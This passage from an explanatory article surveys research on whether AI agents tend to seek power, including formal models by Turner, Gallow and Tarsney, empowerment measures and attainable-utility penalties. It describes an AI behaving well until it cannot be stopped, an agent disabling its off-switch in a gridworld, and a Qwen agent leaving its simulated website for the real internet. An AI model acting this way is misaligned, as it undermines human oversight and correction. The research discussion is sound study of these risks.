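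Yet people could easily train the car to leave its engine off by giving it negative feedback whenever it starts the engine. Finer speed control adds an enormous number of options without making this training any harder. Garfinkel allows that options might matter more in complex cases or for systems that, unlike the car, make plans. Carlsmith replied that the example was still useful.

The fire-exit case involves a system that does plan. Its trainers penalise anything close to violence and also penalise walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training environment has only one such door. The system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it sometimes uses fire exits, but it still rates violent plans very poorly. It is misaligned, but it doesn't seek power. Garfinkel sees no reason why such cases should be rare.

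Carlsmith conceded that caring too little about fire exits doesn't obviously give a system any reason to seek power. He suggested that goals about outcomes may be more closely linked to power than rules about how to act are, and said he needed to be clearer about this.

In a variant closer to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, trainers penalise a system for approaching doors with "EXIT" painted in green, and the system then encounters a door with the word in red. Garfinkel accepts that the system may walk through it. But he thinks that if trainers had consistently penalised every form of coercion, it would take an extremely large failure of generalisation to produce a system that tries to conquer the world. Krakovna and Kramar's model treats the red sign and a new opportunity for violence alike, as unvisited states in which training does not constrain behaviour, whereas Garfinkel expects training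 to constrain violence far more than it constrains walking through the red door.

Carlsmith agreed that training a system to dislike bad forms of power-seeking might work, even if its other objectives were flawed, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. But he warned that a system trained not to murder people might freeze them instead, and that trainers can't penalise everything that looks like power-seeking, because they want systems to survive and to learn useful information.

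Carlsmith worried most that a system might acquire an objective such as learning as much science as possible, realise that open misconduct would get it corrected, and behave well until nobody could stop it. Trainers would then be rewarding good conduct that came from bad motives. He admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and that he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen. The story would explain how a planner could pass every test that Garfinkel describes. But the system must first acquire an objective that makes power worth waiting for, and the toy car example shows that having many options doesn't supply one.

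Thorstad expects failures of generalisation to lessen as systems become more capable and train on more varied data. In one experiment he discusses, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He doubts that a language model trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge would make a comparable mistake. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This answer is good evidence that the model understands the objection to the plan, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task.

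### Turner's later doubts

Turner came to doubt the value of the theorems because of what they assume about optimal policies and rewards. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued in an online exchange that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". The optimal policy for a human, for example, would probably include being born with unlimited knowledge, which does not help predict how people behave. Turner had defended the theorems as a first step, like a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere. He argued that if avoiding shutdown serves most goals better, a reasonably intelligent agent could work that out without following an optimal policy.

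Ngo answered that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon. In his view, an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He added that the goals agents learn might be very different from the reward functions in the theorems, and that neural networks might easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan for outcomes.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right", that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree", and that ignoring the point had made his work "way less impactful". He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning goals that a system represents internally and uses in planning. If he is right, the theorems might describe how a system's goals shape its plans, but someone would first have to find out whether it has such goals and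 what they are.

In his warning of 16 May 2023 on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alex Turner referred readers to his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argued that rewards change a network during training but don't necessarily become what it pursues. He didn't extend the warning to his paper with Tadepalli, which he said treats reward functions more realistically.

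In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, published on 5 March 2024, Turner wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blamed this on the widespread idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward. He remained concerned about other dangers, including people deliberately building AI agents, but saw too little evidence that future language models would become an existential risk unless someone directed them towards large-scale tasks.

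These doubts most weaken the inference from optimal policies to trained systems. They are less of a problem for Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which allows the learned goal to differ from the training reward but still assumes that the agent has a goal.

Ngo still expects power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), on which he is lead author, gives an argument close to Carlsmith's. A system with broad misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misconduct, and the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. Unlike the counting arguments, this one supports Goal Pursuit with an account of how training works, but it assumes a system that already has broad misaligned goals. Ngo and his co-authors present the final step, in which such systems gain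 enough power to threaten humanity, as speculation.

Even if power is useful for most goals, we may not be able to predict much from that fact. Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options, and that predictions are more likely to succeed where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

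## Comparing and measuring power when an agent's goals are unknown

To compare how much power two options give an agent, we have to assume something about what the agent might want, or about which outcomes count as different. Computing POWER requires a probability distribution over goals. Other approaches require weaker assumptions, but they either leave some pairs of options unranked or measure something further from the ordinary meaning of "power".

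### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. Gallow randomly assigns each way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. Each outcome includes the agent's own choices, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might also mind taking a break to seize resources.

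Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one of any two acts. For example, if its only options are exterminating humanity and gardening, there is a 50% chance that it prefers extermination.

Biases can appear when there are more acts. Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution, and the agent can choose one sure outcome or either of two coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. The expected value of a coin toss is an average of two numbers, so it is very high or very low less often than the value of the sure outcome. The sure outcome is therefore best about 37% of the time, and each coin toss about 32%. In general, the agent is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for the sure outcome and 0.71 for a coin toss.

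The agent also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it can see ten prizes in advance, one for each of the next ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it passes up that prize nine times in ten.

A similar calculation favours an agent keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. Only one of the three possible results follows from the change. If the values of the three results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is compatible with their claim, because it only gives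 the odds in particular decisions.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, including survival and acquiring resources. An agent that improves its own cognition may even leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Keeping choices open can also mean risking death. In one of Gallow's cases, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option.

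Gallow gives two reasons to doubt that the agent would disempower people to protect its options. Other decision-makers tend to force more decisions on an agent, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. A plan to eliminate people may also depend on how they respond, which would leave more to chance than the alternatives. Even if there is a bias toward disempowering people, it may be slight. Similarly, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

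One reader of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected in a comment that we can infer little about first steps from even odds between any two complete plans. Almost every agent's best plan could begin with improving its technology, even if no single plan of that kind is more likely than not to beat a given rival. Gallow had already replied that there are two opposing biases, since early power-seeking leads to more plans but makes their results less predictable, and did not know which was stronger. The reader then described a case with neither bias, in which everything is predictable and the number of actions stays the same, but better technology lets each action change the world ten times as much.

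Whether the agent wants the technology in this case depends on Gallow's independence condition. Under this condition, the value of one world gives no information about the value of others, so a large change is no more likely than a small one to lead to a good world. But most goals people can think of give similar worlds similar values. For an agent with such a goal, small changes lead to worlds about as good as the present one, while large changes let it choose among worlds that vary much more in value. The condition therefore removes one of the main reasons for wanting technology and resources, so finding no bias towards them when the condition holds is weak evidence about agents with more ordinary goals.

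### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* does not assume independence. It models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. From any point in the tree, each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

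Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utility function, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. Reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes doesn't change the function's probability, every region of possible functions has a probability above zero, and with probability 1 the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally.

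Tarsney then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. A power relation is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two options is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

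Four definitions of power meet these standards to different degrees:

| Option X gives more power than option Y if… | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | Strict |
| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range, so X can improve on each of them in any direction | Absolute |
| X offers a copy of Y's lotteries, with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
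| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's range | Strict |

A relabelled copy with some extra lotteries supports only weak convergence, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen X without them.

Under the definition in the top row, survival gives more power than death if a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Tarsney grants that this condition is an idealisation. Gallow's agent might care whether it is dead or merely idle. The two options would then share no outcomes, so neither could contain the other, and only the definitions that allow relabelling could rank them.

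Real options usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking that compares every pair of options is even weakly convergent. A small version of the proof uses a canteen that serves one of three dishes at random. A diner with a veto can remove one dish and get each of the others with probability 1/2. A diner with a vote can raise one dish's probability to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

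Suppose the diner values the best dish at 1, the worst at 0 and the third at m. The veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the vote (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better when m is above 1/3, as it is for someone who would be happy with any dish but one. Someone who likes only one dish would do better with the vote.

Counting the members of an orbit doesn't settle which option gives more power. The veto and the vote treat all dishes alike, so reassigning the values among the dishes never changes which option is better. The veto is better for every member of the orbit if m is above 1/3, and the vote is better if m is below 1/3. To say which is better for most diners, we need to know how common different values of m are. If the values of the dishes are independent and uniform, the veto is better with probability 2/3.

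Tarsney also considers measuring power numerically, as the highest probability an agent could give an event, averaged over all possible events. The veto scores higher than the vote on this measure (about 0.69 versus 0.65), but someone who likes only one dish would still prefer the vote.

If the diner could instead name a dish and get it 99% of the time, with the other two equally likely otherwise, this would be worth 0.99 to someone who likes only one dish, compared with 0.6 for the vote. It would be worth 0.995 to someone who dislikes only one, compared with 1 for the veto. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any alternative whatever the agent's goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power.

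Someone who dislikes only one dish and can already veto it would give up nothing for full control of the menu. Whether an agent would take risks for more power depends on how well it can do without that power. Tarsney adds that the thesis may predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and seeking more is often risky.

An agent can have absolute power in this sense without having power over humans. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept any suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without taking power from the others. Once people want different things and stop deferring, one person can be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open the formal question of when agents would have reason to disempower one another.

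### Empowerment

Empowerment does not require any assumption about goals. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later:

Empowermentₙ(s) = max I(actions; observation n steps later), starting from state s

Mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including at random.

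Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment can reach eight different observations, and chooses its actions so that all eight are equally likely. An onlooker who didn't know the actions would need three yes-or-no questions to identify the result (log₂ 8 = 3), while one who knew them would need none, so the agent's empowerment is 3 bits. An agent that has shut down can reach only one observation, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

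Someone still has to choose the number of steps and decide which observations count as different. Eight observations that differ only in the colour of a lamp also give 3 bits, even if almost no goal depends on the lamp.

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment can give strange results, and that it may never converge as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent in a hall must move to one of two rooms, then return to the hall, and so on. Its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps and 0 bits over an even number. POWER does converge as γ approaches 1, in this case to 7/12 if rewards are independent and uniform.

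Their other counterexample concerns the route an agent takes. In a simple version, two buildings each have two middle rooms, followed by two final rooms where the agent can stay. In the first building, each middle room leads to a different final room. In the second, both middle rooms lead to both final rooms. In either building, the agent could be in either of two rooms after each step, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But POWER is higher in the second building, because only there can the agent choose its favourite middle room and its favourite final room independently.

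Turner and colleagues suggest that one could fix empowerment by measuring how much information actions can carry about the whole sequence of states. The first building has two possible sequences and the second has four, so the agent's empowerment would be 1 bit in the first and 2 bits in the second. They still think POWER suits MDPs better.

Some research measures people's empowerment instead of the AI's. In a two-player game, an AI agent that minimised the human's empowerment behaved as an adversary, while other studies found that maximising human empowerment made agents helpful. This measure is more relevant to disempowerment, but someone with many possible future observations could still have no influence over the course of civilisation.

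### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version of empowerment, called "effective empowerment", from records of what agents read and did. It is an average over the states the agent visits and over later times, with distant times counting less. The measure uses the agent's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over possible behaviours, so an agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, however much that action changed the world.

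The researchers trained neural networks to relate each observation to later ones, both with and without information about the agent's action. The difference between the two results shows how much the action matters. They gave the agents many different goals to produce varied behaviour, but the calculation didn't use those goals.

They first tested the method in a grid and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which are both small enough to calculate the values directly. Their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values, where 1 means identical rankings.

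They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all models from 2025 or earlier, on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. On three of the four types of site, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with task reward. It had little relation to reward on the shopping site, and the correlation across all the WebArena results was only 0.39. Qwen's effective empowerment was high on the simulated Reddit site even though it did badly at the tasks. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit.

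Results from a customer-service test also depended on the setting. On the airline tasks, Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, which matched their ranking by reward. On the retail tasks, which all three nearly always failed, the ranking reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages raised their scores.

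Song and colleagues' closest test of power-seeking used a modified shopping site where agents had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative estimate reflects error in the method. The difference between valid and invalid details was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

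This is good evidence that the method can pick out some actions that give an agent more access, without anyone listing them in advance. It doesn't show that the agent sought access for its own purposes, because the task required logging in. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean power-seeking, and that their measure misses indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. An AI system that gained power by persuading people might therefore score low.

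### Penalties on attainable utility

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2020 to make agents more cautious. The agent has a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random reward functions. Before it acts, it compares how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after the action with how well it could do so after doing nothing:

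Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent subtracts a scaled version of this penalty from its main reward. It uses the auxiliary goals only to detect changes in what it could do, and never pursues them.

In one gridworld experiment, an agent could disable an off-switch on the way to its goal. An ordinary agent disabled it, but an agent penalised for changes in its attainable utility for auxiliary goals did not, because staying on would have increased that utility. When the researchers penalised only decreases, the agent disabled the switch.

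The penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities, which include both gains in power and side effects. Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could get a value of 4 under each of two auxiliary goals. An action that raises both values to 6 has a penalty of 4, and so does an action that raises one to 6 and lowers the other to 2, although the second action leaves the average at 4. If the penalty instead averaged the signed changes over random goals, it would be close to the change in POWER.

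A small penalty limits how much power an agent can gain with respect to the auxiliary goals, since its average ability to achieve them can't rise by more than the average size of the individual changes. But a large penalty doesn't necessarily mean the agent has gained power. The penalty can also fail to reflect harm to people if that harm doesn't change what the agent itself can achieve.

### Computing POWER

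In small deterministic environments, a computer can calculate POWER, and Turner and colleagues provide code that does this for independent, uniformly distributed rewards. In a gridworld, one can also estimate POWER at each square by averaging over many random draws of the rewards.

Suppose an agent on an open 5-by-5 grid can stay put or move to an adjacent square. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. From a corner, the agent can choose from three squares, counting its own, so POWER is about 3/4. From the centre, it can choose from five, so POWER is about 5/6. If γ is close to 1, the agent has time to reach the best of the 25 squares from anywhere, and POWER is about 25/26, or 0.96, throughout the grid. Walls that confine the agent to two squares reduce this to 2/3.

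Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI system deployed in a company. It would require listing the states the company could be in and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, accounting for how people and other AI systems react. A thousand features that can each be on or off already give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The system also sees only part of its environment, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Even with all this information, someone would have to choose the distribution of goals.

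Suboptimal POWER doesn't require perfect policies, and researchers can approximate it by giving a system many goals and recording how well it does. Song and colleagues did something similar in grid experiments, where they chose the target square at random and averaged the agent's rewards. With language models, testers can set a new goal by changing the instructions. But testers choose which goals to include, and a system might not try equally hard at all of them. They also need to reset the environment before each attempt, which is easy with a simulated website but impossible with a real company or country.
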